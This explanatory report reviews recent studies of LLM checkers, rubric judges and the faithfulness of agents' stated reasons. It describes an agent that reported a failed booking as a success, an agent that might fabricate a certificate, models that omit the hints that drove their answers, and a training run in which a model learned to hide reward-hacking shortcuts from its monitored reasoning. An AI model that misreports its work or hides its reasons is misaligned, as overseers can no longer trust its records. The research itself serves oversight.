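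The certificate gets through because every criterion counts equally. For programming problems, Wang and colleagues required a message to satisfy every criterion, which would have stopped the certificate. But under that rule, a single error by the checker can reject a faultless message. Suppose a checker judges each of five criteria correctly 89% of the time, and its errors are independent. A faultless message would then pass on its first attempt only 56% of the time with a 100% threshold, but 99% of the time with a 60% threshold. A message with one real fault would pass 7% of the time with the 100% threshold and 94% of the time with the 60% threshold. An operator could avoid this trade-off by rejecting any message that fails the criterion about missing documents and applying the lower threshold to the other criteria.

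The feedback can also miss the actual error at first, as in one published case. An agent working on a geometry problem about a nine-sided polygon used the internal angles instead of the external ones and answered 18 + 7π. The first check flagged the message, but its feedback only discouraged an assumption about quarter circles, and the agent gave the same answer again. The second check identified the angle error, and the agent then answered 18 + 2π, which was correct and satisfied all five criteria.

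### Gains and costs

The checker raised average accuracy on nine maths benchmarks from 50.86% to 53.69% for a team in which a model chose which agent worked next, and from 51.15% to 52.74% for a team that worked in a fixed order. On four programming benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 46.63% to 48.37%.

The averages give a benchmark with 30 problems as much weight as one with 1,319. If each problem is weighted equally, the first team's gain is 1.5 points instead of 2.8, or about 45 more correct answers out of 3,048.

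Wang and colleagues also changed parts of the system one at a time, using the same team and maths benchmarks:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No checker | 50.86% |
| Agents review their own work, no rubric | 48.89% |
| Criteria picked at random | 51.65% |
| One general criterion about correct logic | 52.35% |
| Duplicates left in the bank | 52.32% |
| At most three criteria per message | 52.55% |
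| At most seven criteria per message | 51.39% |
| Threshold of 40% | 51.27% |
| Threshold of 100% | 52.31% |
| At most one revision | 52.08% |
| At most four revisions | 51.75% |
| Full system | 53.69% |

A single general criterion produced more than half of the full system's gain, so much of the benefit seems to come from having any separate check. The full system's settings beat every alternative, but that may be because they suit these benchmarks. An operator with different tasks should expect to adjust them.

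The full system used 2.63 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the team without a checker, and the checker used about half of them. Having the agents review their own work took 2.76 times as many and made them less accurate.

The checker passed 83.3% of messages immediately and another 15.4% after revision, and withheld 1.4%. On the hardest benchmark it withheld only 6.3%, although the agents got just 17% of the final answers right. A message can be correct even if the final answer is wrong, but the checker evidently passed many faulty messages. The agents and the checker all ran on the same small model, Qwen3-8B, so the checker may have missed mistakes for the same reason the agents did. When the whole system ran on Qwen3-14B with the same criteria, the checker raised accuracy from 52.56% to 56.29%.

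These benchmarks grade final answers. They provide no measure of whether checking reduced unsupported justifications, and the agents weren't gathering evidence or buying anything.

### How accurately judges apply a criterion

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 LLM judges on work by research and coding agents. Each of its 2,458 cases pairs an agent's output with one criterion, and the judge must decide whether the output satisfies it. In 1,615 cases the output is a research report, with an average length of 7,100 tokens. The other 843 cases use logs of a coding agent's steps, and these logs average 49,400 tokens.

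Two groups of people labelled every case independently. They agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence. The score is balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of satisfied criteria judged correctly + share of unsatisfied criteria judged correctly)

A judge that approves everything therefore gets 50%, however many criteria the agents satisfied.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding logs |
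|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best judges come close to the human reference, and stronger models have appeared since. But the small Qwen model, which does fairly well on reports, does much worse on coding logs, where the evidence may be spread over dozens of tool calls. A purchasing agent's log would look more like the coding logs than the reports. Peng and colleagues also removed ambiguous or unverifiable criteria, about 6% of the original pool, so a judge would probably do worse with a rubric that still contained them.

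The inspected judges made two main kinds of mistake. Some treated partial evidence as fully satisfying a criterion, and some added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In an example adapted from a real case, the criterion required an agent to keep its hidden instructions confidential. The agent correctly refused to show a user a secret key but mentioned a confidential rule while refusing. The judge approved the response because the agent had refused to reveal secrets, which was true but didn't show that it had kept its instructions confidential.

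Stricter instructions had opposite effects on different judges. On a fifth of the benchmark, a prompt that required criteria to be met explicitly and completely raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding logs by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Taking a majority vote over a judge's repeated answers helped, and most of the gain came from the first three to five votes.

### Rubrics learned from true outcomes

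A log can read well even if the agent failed. It might contain a clear plan and a polite confirmation for an order that never went through. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the credit a judge gives such runs by learning the rubric from cases with known outcomes.

The RubricForge method starts with a general rubric, which a judge applies to training runs. A model then rewrites the rubric using the runs that the judge got wrong and their true outcomes. The new rubric has to describe signs that are visible in a log, so that the judge can apply it without being given the outcome. The system keeps the version that agrees best with the true outcomes on a separate set of runs.

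The main test used τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for shops and airlines in which a program checks whether the agent left the database in the right state. The final rubric had five criteria, such as whether the agent had verified the order and fulfilled the request. Qwen2.5-7B was both the agent and the judge. Of the 62 test runs, 10 succeeded and 52 failed.

| Judge | Failures passed (of 52) | Successes rejected (of 10) | Accuracy |
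|---|---|---|---|
| General rubric | 9 | 8 | 72.6% |
| General rubric with four labelled examples | 17 | 7 | 61.3% |
| Learned rubric | 6 | 8 | 77.4% |
| Rejecting every run | 0 | 10 | 83.9% |

The learned rubric cut false passes by a third, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as about half. The two rubrics disagreed on only three runs, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.248). On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

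An operator would have little use for either judge. The learned rubric passed eight τ-bench runs, six of which had failed. Quinn and colleagues argue that a false pass is worse than a false rejection because a false rejection only requires a retry. That is reasonable up to a point, but this judge rejected eight of the ten successful runs, and rejecting every run would have been more accurate.

The three runs still show that a learned rubric can catch errors. In one, the airline's booking tool returned an error because the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. This run passed under the general rubric and failed under the learned one. However, the first criterion the paper lists as the reason for the failure is successful authentication, which has no obvious connection with a payment error. A reviewer who relied on that criterion would look for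 the fault in the wrong part of the log.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A second judge is only useful as a check on the first if it is right in some of the cases where the first is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* by comparing two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with fast, cheap LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. A decision model receives a question and a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each answer, without writing any text.

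All the judges evaluated the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, from seven benchmarks with human ratings. The texts included chemistry answers, medical conversations and essays by language learners. When the LLM judges took one criterion at a time, Jev was significantly less accurate than an LLM judge in 4 of 27 comparisons, and the Decider was in 5. The LLM judges cost 29 to 357 times as much.

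LLM judges and decision models mostly made the same mistakes, even though only the LLM judges reason before they answer. From each of the seven sets with graded criteria, the researchers took the 12 wrong answers in which Jev was most confident. The three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). If the errors were independent, about 50.3% of verdicts would have matched, even allowing for each judge's usual tendencies. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The vendors' more expensive models mostly repeated these errors too.

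Some of these "errors" may be defensible. In sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were in cases where the raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed marking conventions that were missing from the judges' written criteria. For an auditor, such an omission matters as much as a fault in the models, because it can lead several judges to agree on the same wrong answer.

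The judges that Peng and colleagues tested also seem to share more mistakes than chance would produce, though a second judge could still catch many of the first one's mistakes. Errors by the Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judges in the table above overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs, which the researchers call surprisingly low. But if overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both make, two judges that each erred independently in 10% of cases would overlap by only about 5%.

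Combining judges didn't help much in Rao and Callison-Burch's data. They simulated a system that accepts a decision model's confident answers and sends the rest to an LLM judge. Even with the best possible cutoff, it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points when the second judge was one of the cheap models. The system often saved money, but its confident mistakes would be hard to find because a reviewer who asked another model would usually get the same wrong answer.

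### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

A judge can assess all the rubric's criteria in one call or each criterion in a separate call. Separate calls are meant to prevent the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on others. For example, a judge that has scored supplier A highly for its low price might also give A a higher security score than the documents justify.

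*Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework from Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), uses separate calls by default for this reason. Their experiments don't measure how much this reduces the halo effect, but other studies have compared the two arrangements.

On research reports, Peng and colleagues found little consistent difference between judging criteria separately and judging them together. On coding logs, every model they tested did worse when it judged four or five criteria in one call, often by more than ten points. Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison with decision models used much shorter texts. The conclusions there were about the same either way, and judging the whole rubric at once cut the LLM judges' costs by roughly 18% to 45%. Separate calls therefore seem most worthwhile when the judge has to search a long log.

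The judge's ability matters too. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements in eight settings, one for each combination of two answering models, two judges and two subjects (medicine and science). Judging all criteria together reduced accuracy in seven of the eight. It also made the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, more likely to call a criterion satisfied at every position in the rubric, especially the early and middle ones. The larger judge, gpt-oss-20b, changed much less. The reference labels came from a vote among three stronger models, so mistakes shared by those models could have affected the results.

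These results fit either a halo effect or simple overload. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could change only the price in an offer and check whether the security score changes, both with separate calls and with a single call.

Another approach separates finding the evidence from scoring it. Wang, Ding and colleagues, in *AutoSCORE*, did this for 6,656 school answers and essays. One call to a model extracts the parts of an answer relevant to the rubric, such as a valid conclusion and suggested improvements to an experiment. A second call assigns the score using the extracted parts, the rubric and the original answer.

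Extracting relevant passages before scoring raised the share of exact matches with human scores in 9 of 12 combinations of model and task, compared with scoring in one step. The gains were largest on complex rubrics. With Llama 3.1 70B, exact matches on essays rose from 34.0% to 48.8%, but on a biology task that mostly involved counting points, they fell from 81.6% to 73.9%. The researchers suggest that extraction mistakes may outweigh the benefits on simple tasks. The experiment used older models and didn't test for halo effects. The extracted list is also useful to an auditor, who can see which passages the first call selected and compare them with the original.

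### Abstaining, and learning from examples

A judge sometimes has too little information to apply a criterion. In *Autorubric* it can answer "cannot assess", and the operator chooses how this affects the total. Suppose a supplier meets two yes-or-no criteria with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and the judge can't assess the third, security, which has a weight of 0.2. If the operator counts the missing verdict as zero, the supplier scores

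(0.5 + 0.3) / (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.8

If the operator skips the criterion, its weight also disappears from the denominator, and the supplier gets a perfect score:

(0.5 + 0.3) / (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.0

Skipping was the usual setting in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiments. Skipping is reasonable when a criterion doesn't apply, but it would reward a supplier for leaving out its certificate. The judge would be right to abstain, but someone who saw only the total wouldn't know that it had abstained.

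Operators can also calibrate a judge by showing it examples that people have marked. On 819 decisions about chemistry answers, five examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. They corrected 54 decisions but introduced 32 new errors. In a separate test on chatbot answers, removing the examples lowered accuracy slightly for two models and raised it for a third. Quinn and colleagues' judge got much worse with examples, passing 17 failed runs instead of 9, so an operator should test the examples on cases the judge hasn't seen.

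Language models still have difficulty grading on fine scales. On four graded criteria for chatbot answers, Gemini 3 Flash chose the same level as the reference label in only 38% to 58% of cases, though it was within one level in 85% to 93%. An error of one level can change the outcome of a decision. In the purchasing example, lowering supplier A's security score from 9 to 8 turned its win into a tie, though an error of that size may be harmless when grading a chatbot.

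### Explanations that don't support the verdict

Most of these judges explain their verdicts, and a reviewer will often read the explanation first. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the explanation supports the verdict by giving another model, gpt-oss-120b, the original answer, the criterion, the explanation and the verdict. An explanation failed if it contradicted the verdict, didn't justify it, or was too vague to support it.

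How often a judge's explanation supported its verdict depended on what the operator asked for. In seven of eight settings, explanations supported true-or-false verdicts more often than scores from 0 to 10. When the smaller judge assessed all the criteria together, its explanations became much less consistent with its verdicts. The results for the larger judge were mixed.

In seven of eight settings, explanations also matched verdicts more often when the judge gave its verdict first. A judge that has already written "satisfied" can write an explanation to fit, much as an agent can adjust its scores to suit a choice it has already made. Better agreement therefore doesn't mean that the explanation describes how the judge reached its verdict. Putting the verdict first also made the judges more likely to approve, so they recognised more of the satisfied criteria and fewer of the unsatisfied ones.

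A mismatch between a judge's explanation and its verdict is still useful to a reviewer. If a judge writes that the file contains no certificate and then marks the security criterion as satisfied, at least one of the two is wrong, and a program can send the case to a person. Agreement doesn't show that either is correct, because an explanation can support its verdict and still cite a certificate that doesn't exist.

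### What a checker catches and what it misses

Checkers can most easily catch missed steps and claims that the log contradicts. If a criterion requires the agent to open the certificate before scoring security, a simple program may be enough to check whether the log contains that step. If the booking tool returned an error and the agent reported success, a judge only has to compare the error with the agent's report. Both checks require the log itself, not just the agent's summary.

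Returning the work can then remove the error, since the agent can open the certificate. But an agent told only that its message "cites no certificate" could invent one to satisfy the checker, so the feedback should tell the agent to open the file and allow it to report that no certificate is there.

Other errors are likely to get past both the agent and the checker. If the file contains an outdated certificate with no date, both may accept it. If the rubric has no criterion for financial stability, nothing prompts either to look for signs of bankruptcy. If the rubric has no weights, the checker may resolve the conflict between price and delivery with the same unstated assumption as the agent. If the agent reads a vague promise about data protection generously, a checker that uses a similar model may well do the same. Checkers are also poor at noticing missing reasons when the conclusion is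 right, as Zhao and colleagues found with fifteen judges.

A checker from another developer should catch some of these errors, but Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest that it may catch fewer than an operator expects. They measured the mistakes that judges share with each other, though, and a judge may share more or fewer with the agent it checks. An operator can test this by planting known faults in real logs, including some that the agent failed to notice, and counting how many the checker finds. The test should also include faultless logs, because false alarms take up reviewers' time.

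## Whether the recorded criteria are the ones that drove the choice

A checker can find a missing certificate, but if an agent scores both suppliers accurately and picks supplier B because of list order, the record contains no mistake to find. Discovering the real cause takes an experiment that changes the offers, including their order, and tests whether the agent chooses differently.

Researchers running such experiments either vary the options over many choices and estimate how much each attribute affects the choice, or change a single factor and see whether the choice and the explanation change with it.

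### Estimating weights from choices

Estimating revealed weights usually involves logistic regression, a standard statistical method for outcomes with two possible values. Suppose the purchasing agent chooses between several hundred pairs of suppliers whose scores vary independently. An analyst then fits

ln( P(A) / P(B) ) = β₀ + Σₖ βₖ · ( sₖ(A) − sₖ(B) )

Here P(A) is the probability that the agent picks A, and sₖ(A) is A's score on criterion k. The coefficient βₖ measures how strongly a one-point lead on that criterion pushes the agent towards A, and β₀ captures any preference for the position in which A appears. Dividing each βₖ by the sum of all the βₖ gives the revealed weights.

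An invented result might look like this:

| Criterion | Stated weight | Revealed weight (βₖ) | A's lead | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.5 | 0.2 | +2 | +0.4 |
| Delivery | 0.3 | 0.6 | −4 | −2.4 |
| Security | 0.2 | 0.2 | +2 | +0.4 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | | −1.6 |

With β₀ at zero, the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^1.6), or about 17%. This agent would order from B about five times out of six, although A scores higher on its stated weights, 7.3 to 7.1. Delivery is the only criterion that makes it more likely to choose B, so a record that gave price or security as the reason for ordering from B would be misleading.

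The size of the coefficients matters as well as their ratio. If all three were twice as large, the revealed weights would be the same, but the agent would pick A only about 4% of the time. Larger coefficients mean that the agent follows its priorities more consistently, with less randomness in its choices.

Real purchase histories are often poor data for estimating an agent's weights. If every fast supplier is also expensive, a regression can't separate a taste for speed from indifference to price, so it is better to run the agent on invented offers. Each pair of offers should appear in both orders, because the agent may favor one position. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fitted such a regression to models' choices between hotel rooms and found that every model had a built-in preference for one of the two positions. The study also expressed the weights in money,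 which a buyer may find easier to judge. People valued each additional floor at about HK$22, and all the models valued it at much less.

A gap between stated and revealed weights can also come from how researchers measure either one. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people stated what they valued in chatbot answers and then rated answers. Their stated priorities were almost unrelated to their ratings when the researchers measured qualities by features of the text, but positively related when the researchers used other participants' perceptions of the same qualities. Likewise, a purchasing agent might seem to ignore delivery because the analyst measured promised days, while the agent looked at the supplier's history of delays.

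Stated weights can also be an artefact of the question. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the option of answering questions about their preferences with "equal preference" or "depends", and they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. If a form requires a weight for price, a model will supply one even if it has no settled view about price.

Still, revealed weights seem to be the better guide to behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that, for choices with uncertain outcomes, revealed weights described models' later actions substantially better than stated preferences did.

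### Changing one factor

A simpler test needs only one decision. If the agent writes that it chose A over B because A was cheaper, the experimenter raises A's price above B's and runs the choice again. *Position* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful if the model behaves as the reasoning implies after researchers change the factors cited as decisive.

An unchanged choice isn't always evidence that the stated reason was unfaithful. In the example above, price has a real weight of 0.2, but removing A's lead on price would only lower A's chance of winning from 17% to 12%. Someone who ran the choice once with the lead and once without it would usually see B win both times and might wrongly conclude that price had no effect. Repeating each version gives a better estimate of the effect.

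A changed choice isn't conclusive either, because any edit can affect what a model chooses. Rastogi controlled for this by adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. *Why2Speak* (2026) found the same problem in tests that tamper with a model's written reasoning. The models had to decide whether to intervene in a conversation, and disrupting the format of their reasoning changed some decisions. When the researchers compared real reasoning with neutral filler text, they found that the content had a modest effect, much smaller than it had appeared from simply counting changed decisions.

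### Models with known weights

Researchers usually don't know how much weight a model actually gives each criterion, so when the model's stated weights differ from the estimated ones, either could be wrong. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to use known weights.

They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each decision-maker had a random weight from −100 to 100 for each attribute. A negative weight means that less is better, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers trained both models on 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in all, without including the weights in the training data.

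Each model then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate its attribute weights from those choices. The estimates correlated strongly with the intended weights, at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the models stated how heavily they weighted each attribute. They couldn't see their earlier choices, so they couldn't infer the weights from them.

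| What the researchers compared with the revealed weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stated by the original model, without training on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights stated after training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights stated after further training in reporting them | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

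The first row controls for common sense. If the trained models had only been guessing what a condo buyer normally wants, the original versions should have guessed about as well. They guessed worse, so the trained models must have had some information about their own weights.

The researchers trained each model further on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. This raised both correlations to about 0.75. The highest figure that Plunkett and colleagues found in studies of people was about 0.80.

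The last two rows show whether the improvement transfers to preferences the models already had. The researchers introduced 100 new characters, so a model had to rely on its own idea of, say, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Training in reporting helped here too, but this evidence is somewhat weaker because the weights were no longer random and a model could have guessed many of them from common sense. In both tests, the models may also have learned how to use the answer scale, such as entering a negative number for noise if they prefer quiet. That would raise the correlation without giving a model any new access to its own decision-making.

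Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices may have taught the models to state matching weights as a side effect. An auditor would care more about whether the stated weights are accurate than about how the model produced them. But if that accuracy is a side effect of this training, it might not appear in a model that acquired its preferences in another way.

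### Relying on a single record

Suppose a reviewer has one record from an agent whose stated and revealed weights correlate at 0.5, and the record gives price more weight than delivery. If both sets of weights follow a bell curve, the chance that the revealed weights have the same order is

½ + arcsin(r) / π

With r = 0.5, the reviewer has a two-thirds chance of being right about which of two criteria mattered more, compared with one half for a coin toss. With r = 0.75, the chance is about 77%. The order of two stated weights is more reliable when the difference between them is larger.

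A correlation of 0.5 also means that the stated weights account for only a quarter of the variation in the revealed ones (0.5² = 0.25). Knowing the stated weight of price would reduce the typical error in estimating its revealed weight by about 13%.

Even this is probably too optimistic for one record, because Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten reports for each character, while a decision record normally contains one. Both figures also describe a model's general tendency, so they can't show that a particular order from A followed it. A position effect or randomness could have decided that choice instead.

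Stated weights with this accuracy could still help someone reviewing hundreds of records decide which criteria to test. But they are a weak basis for telling a rejected supplier that it lost on price.

### What models name as decisive

Many records contain only a main reason, without weights. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested explanations of this kind on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with two levels of reasoning.

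The models chose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, and each was rated higher than the other on at least one. For drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the goal was the better outcome for patients over five years. The model answered with its choice and the attribute it named as most important, such as "A. Safety."

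The researchers fitted a logistic regression for each model, setting and theme on 400 problems and tested it on another 100. They presented every problem in four versions, which varied the order of the attributes and swapped the options, and ran each version three times. They defined the driver of each choice as the attribute that contributed most towards the option the regression predicted.

The regression predicted 80.4% of the choices in the test problems. Giving every attribute equal weight predicted 69.2%, and counting the attributes on which each option was ahead predicted 63.4%. So the models had fairly stable priorities that went beyond adding up advantages. But the attribute they named matched the one that drove the choice in only 61.0% of cases.

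That 61.0% is hard to interpret without a baseline. Naming one of the four attributes at random would match the driver about a quarter of the time, but a model would rarely name an attribute on which its choice was behind. The chosen option was often ahead on only one or two attributes. If low, medium and high were equally likely, picking at random among the attributes on which it was ahead would match the driver in roughly 55% of cases. Even a model that always named its true reason couldn't have scored much above 80%, because when the regression mispredicts a choice, the driver it identifies supports the option that the model rejected.

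Close calls explain some of the mismatches. When the two largest contributions to a choice were nearly equal, the model named an attribute other than the one that drove its choice 42.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% when they were furthest apart. The models also weren't naming attributes at random. In control versions, the researchers replaced the drugs' durability with the symmetry of their packaging or the thickness of the border on their labels, and models named these in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases.

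In all three themes, more reasoning brought the attribute a model named closer to the one that drove its choice for both GPT-5 models and Qwen, but had the opposite effect for Ministral. Across themes and settings, the rate ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano on software to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini on policy, so an operator can't assume that the average applies to a particular agent and task.

Freedman and Toni also tried a method closer to a rubric. In a new conversation, the model rated how decisive each attribute was from 0 to 1, and a program added up the ratings. The highest-rated attribute matched the driver in 61.3% of cases, hardly different from the direct answers. But the choices implied by the ratings were more consistent, agreeing 83.8% of the time across versions and repeats of the same problem, compared with 73.3% for direct choices. Getting the same rubric from two runs of an agent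 therefore doesn't show an auditor that the rubric accurately explains the choice.

### Removing the stated reason

To find out whether the drivers really mattered, Freedman and Toni removed attributes one at a time, or set them to medium for both options, and asked again. They did this for three combinations of model and theme. Where the model's named attribute and the regression's driver disagreed, the results were:

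| Change to the problem | Named attribute | Regression's driver |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute removed | 36.0% of choices changed | 59.2% |
| Attribute set to medium for both options | 30.6% | 59.6% |

In the 314 such cases, the regression identified an influential attribute much more often than the model did. The named attribute may have had some effect, but how much is unclear. Across all the models, two runs of the same problem led to different choices about 27% of the time with no attribute changed, although that figure includes runs with the options or attributes in a different order.

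The pattern was similar in a harder task, in which two of the models chose between six-attribute plans for protecting a hospital from cyberattacks. The regression predicted 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89.0% of Qwen's, while the attributes they named matched the driver in 64.4% and 56.0% of cases. Setting an attribute to the same level for both plans changed which attribute the models named more often than it changed which plan they chose. This is partly reasonable, because an attribute on which the plans are equal can't decide the choice.

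Freedman and Toni call this "superficial belief", meaning that the models act as if they had priorities but can only partially state them. They treat the regression as a reconstruction rather than the truth about what happened inside the model, though two alternative formulas gave nearly the same results. All the problems were artificial, and the prompt contained every relevant fact. When an agent searches for its own evidence, more things can influence its choice, and a regression can include only those that researchers thought to measure.

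### The priorities of LLM judges

An LLM judge also has to turn separate criteria into one verdict. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how 21 judges did this on 50,013 pairs of chatbot answers. Each judge picked the better answer overall and, in separate calls, compared the answers on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how much each attribute mattered to each judge's overall verdict.

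The judges often saw the same differences between answers but disagreed about which answer was better. After the researchers excluded two judges with severe position bias, pairs of judges who picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For a question about home workouts, all 19 remaining judges found one answer more specific, and the 18 with consistent judgments on insight found the other more insightful, but eight judges preferred one answer overall and 11 preferred the other. Agreement was lower on some important attributes, including factual accuracy (64.2%).

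Each judge's weights were stable, with a reliability of 0.911 to 0.986 (1 is perfect) between estimates from two halves of the data. The average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.609, and it was 0.575 when the researchers fitted every judge's verdicts to the same attribute comparisons. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, gave empathy more weight than correctness. Replacing one judge with another may therefore change the priorities behind the verdicts even if the rubric stays the same.

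This stability helps testing, because an operator could estimate a judge's weights once and expect them to hold until the model or the kind of task changes. Cao and colleagues caution that the weights describe the judge's behaviour, not its internal calculation, and that a judge may weigh attributes differently from question to question.

They also tested whether a rubric prompt sets the weights a judge uses. For each of four judges and each data source, they picked six influential attributes and listed them as criteria in the prompt. They compared this with reweighting, in which a program combined the judge's existing comparisons on the same six attributes, using weights learned from labelled examples. Accuracy means agreement with the labels. Weight alignment measures how closely the judge's revealed weights matched all 87 target weights, with 100 as a perfect match.

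| Judge | Accuracy, no rubric | Accuracy, rubric | Accuracy, reweighting | Alignment, no rubric | Alignment, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% | 58.9 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% | 60.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 51.2 | 71.5 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 69.9 | 71.9 |

The rubric improved every judge's accuracy, but it didn't always bring their weights closer to the target. Two judges' weights moved much closer, while Llama-4-Scout's hardly changed. The smallest Qwen model became more accurate even though its weights moved further from the target, so a judge can reach better verdicts without weighting the criteria as intended.

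The rubrics in this experiment named criteria without stating weights, so each judge had to supply its own, as in the cases that *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* calls silent value completion. A rubric that states weights, such as "price 0.5", might control the judge's weights better. An operator could test this by lowering the number to 0.3 and checking whether the revealed weight of price falls.

### Written reasoning as evidence

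Researchers have tested the faithfulness of free-form reasoning for longer than that of rubrics. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a biased prompt, such as one in which the correct answer to every worked example was option A, could influence a model's answer, and that the model could then give plausible reasons for the answer without mentioning the bias.

Many later models write out long reasoning before they answer, which could reveal more about what drove the answer. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tested this in 2025 by giving reasoning models hints and checking whether they mentioned the ones they used. According to the summary in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the models did so less than 20% of the time. Reasoning models have generally been more faithful than other models, but they still leave out a good deal.

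Whether a model discloses an influence on its answer may depend on whether that influence seems harmful or helpful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If a purchasing agent behaved the same way, its record might mention a misleading note in the file but omit the note that led it to the right supplier.

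Hints are artificial, and a model might treat them differently from ordinary information. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) therefore looked for unfaithful reasoning without using planted hints. Its method generates explanations of a model's behaviour and tests them by changing the prompt. In some cases, the model's reasoning gave a wrong cause. In others, it contained no false statement but left out an important part of the decision, so nobody could have predicted the action from the text. The paper also cites earlier work in which models answered yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with reasoning to support each answer.

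More recent models also give explanations that don't reliably match what drove their decisions. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on decisions where one option was to halt a deployment. The researchers changed facts in the scenario and compared the effect on the decision with the model's explanation. Some changes affected decisions substantially, but the explanations rarely mentioned them. When the researchers increased a probability, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in 92% to 97% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

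A model can notice a higher probability and reasonably decide that it isn't high enough to matter, so the high rate of mentions isn't unfaithful in itself. The mentions become misleading when a reviewer treats every factor in the explanation as a cause. Numbers are also easier to mention than changes in wording, which may partly explain the contrast.

Written reasoning can still affect what models do. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers took the prompt from one decision and attached reasoning from another decision that had led to a different action. They did this for 396 pairs, cutting off the borrowed reasoning near the beginning, in the middle or near the end. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the action that matched the prompt. When the reasoning was cut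 off near the end, the model preferred the action that matched it in 68.9% of cases.

Reasoning can influence an action and still be incomplete. Suppose list order makes an agent start by looking for B's advantages. It then writes two paragraphs about B's fast delivery, and those paragraphs lead it to buy from B. Replacing them with different paragraphs would change its choice, so they had an effect, but they don't mention that list order made the agent start with B. A rubric that the agent fills in before choosing could work the same way. Its scores would influence the choice without showing what influenced the scores.

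### Training that discourages honest reasons

Developers might try to improve an agent's reasons by penalizing bad ones during training. An accident at Google illustrates a risk of doing this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly.

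Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

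If the features of the solutions fairly measure how many shortcuts there were, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to about 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to about 80. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen what looked like a large improvement.

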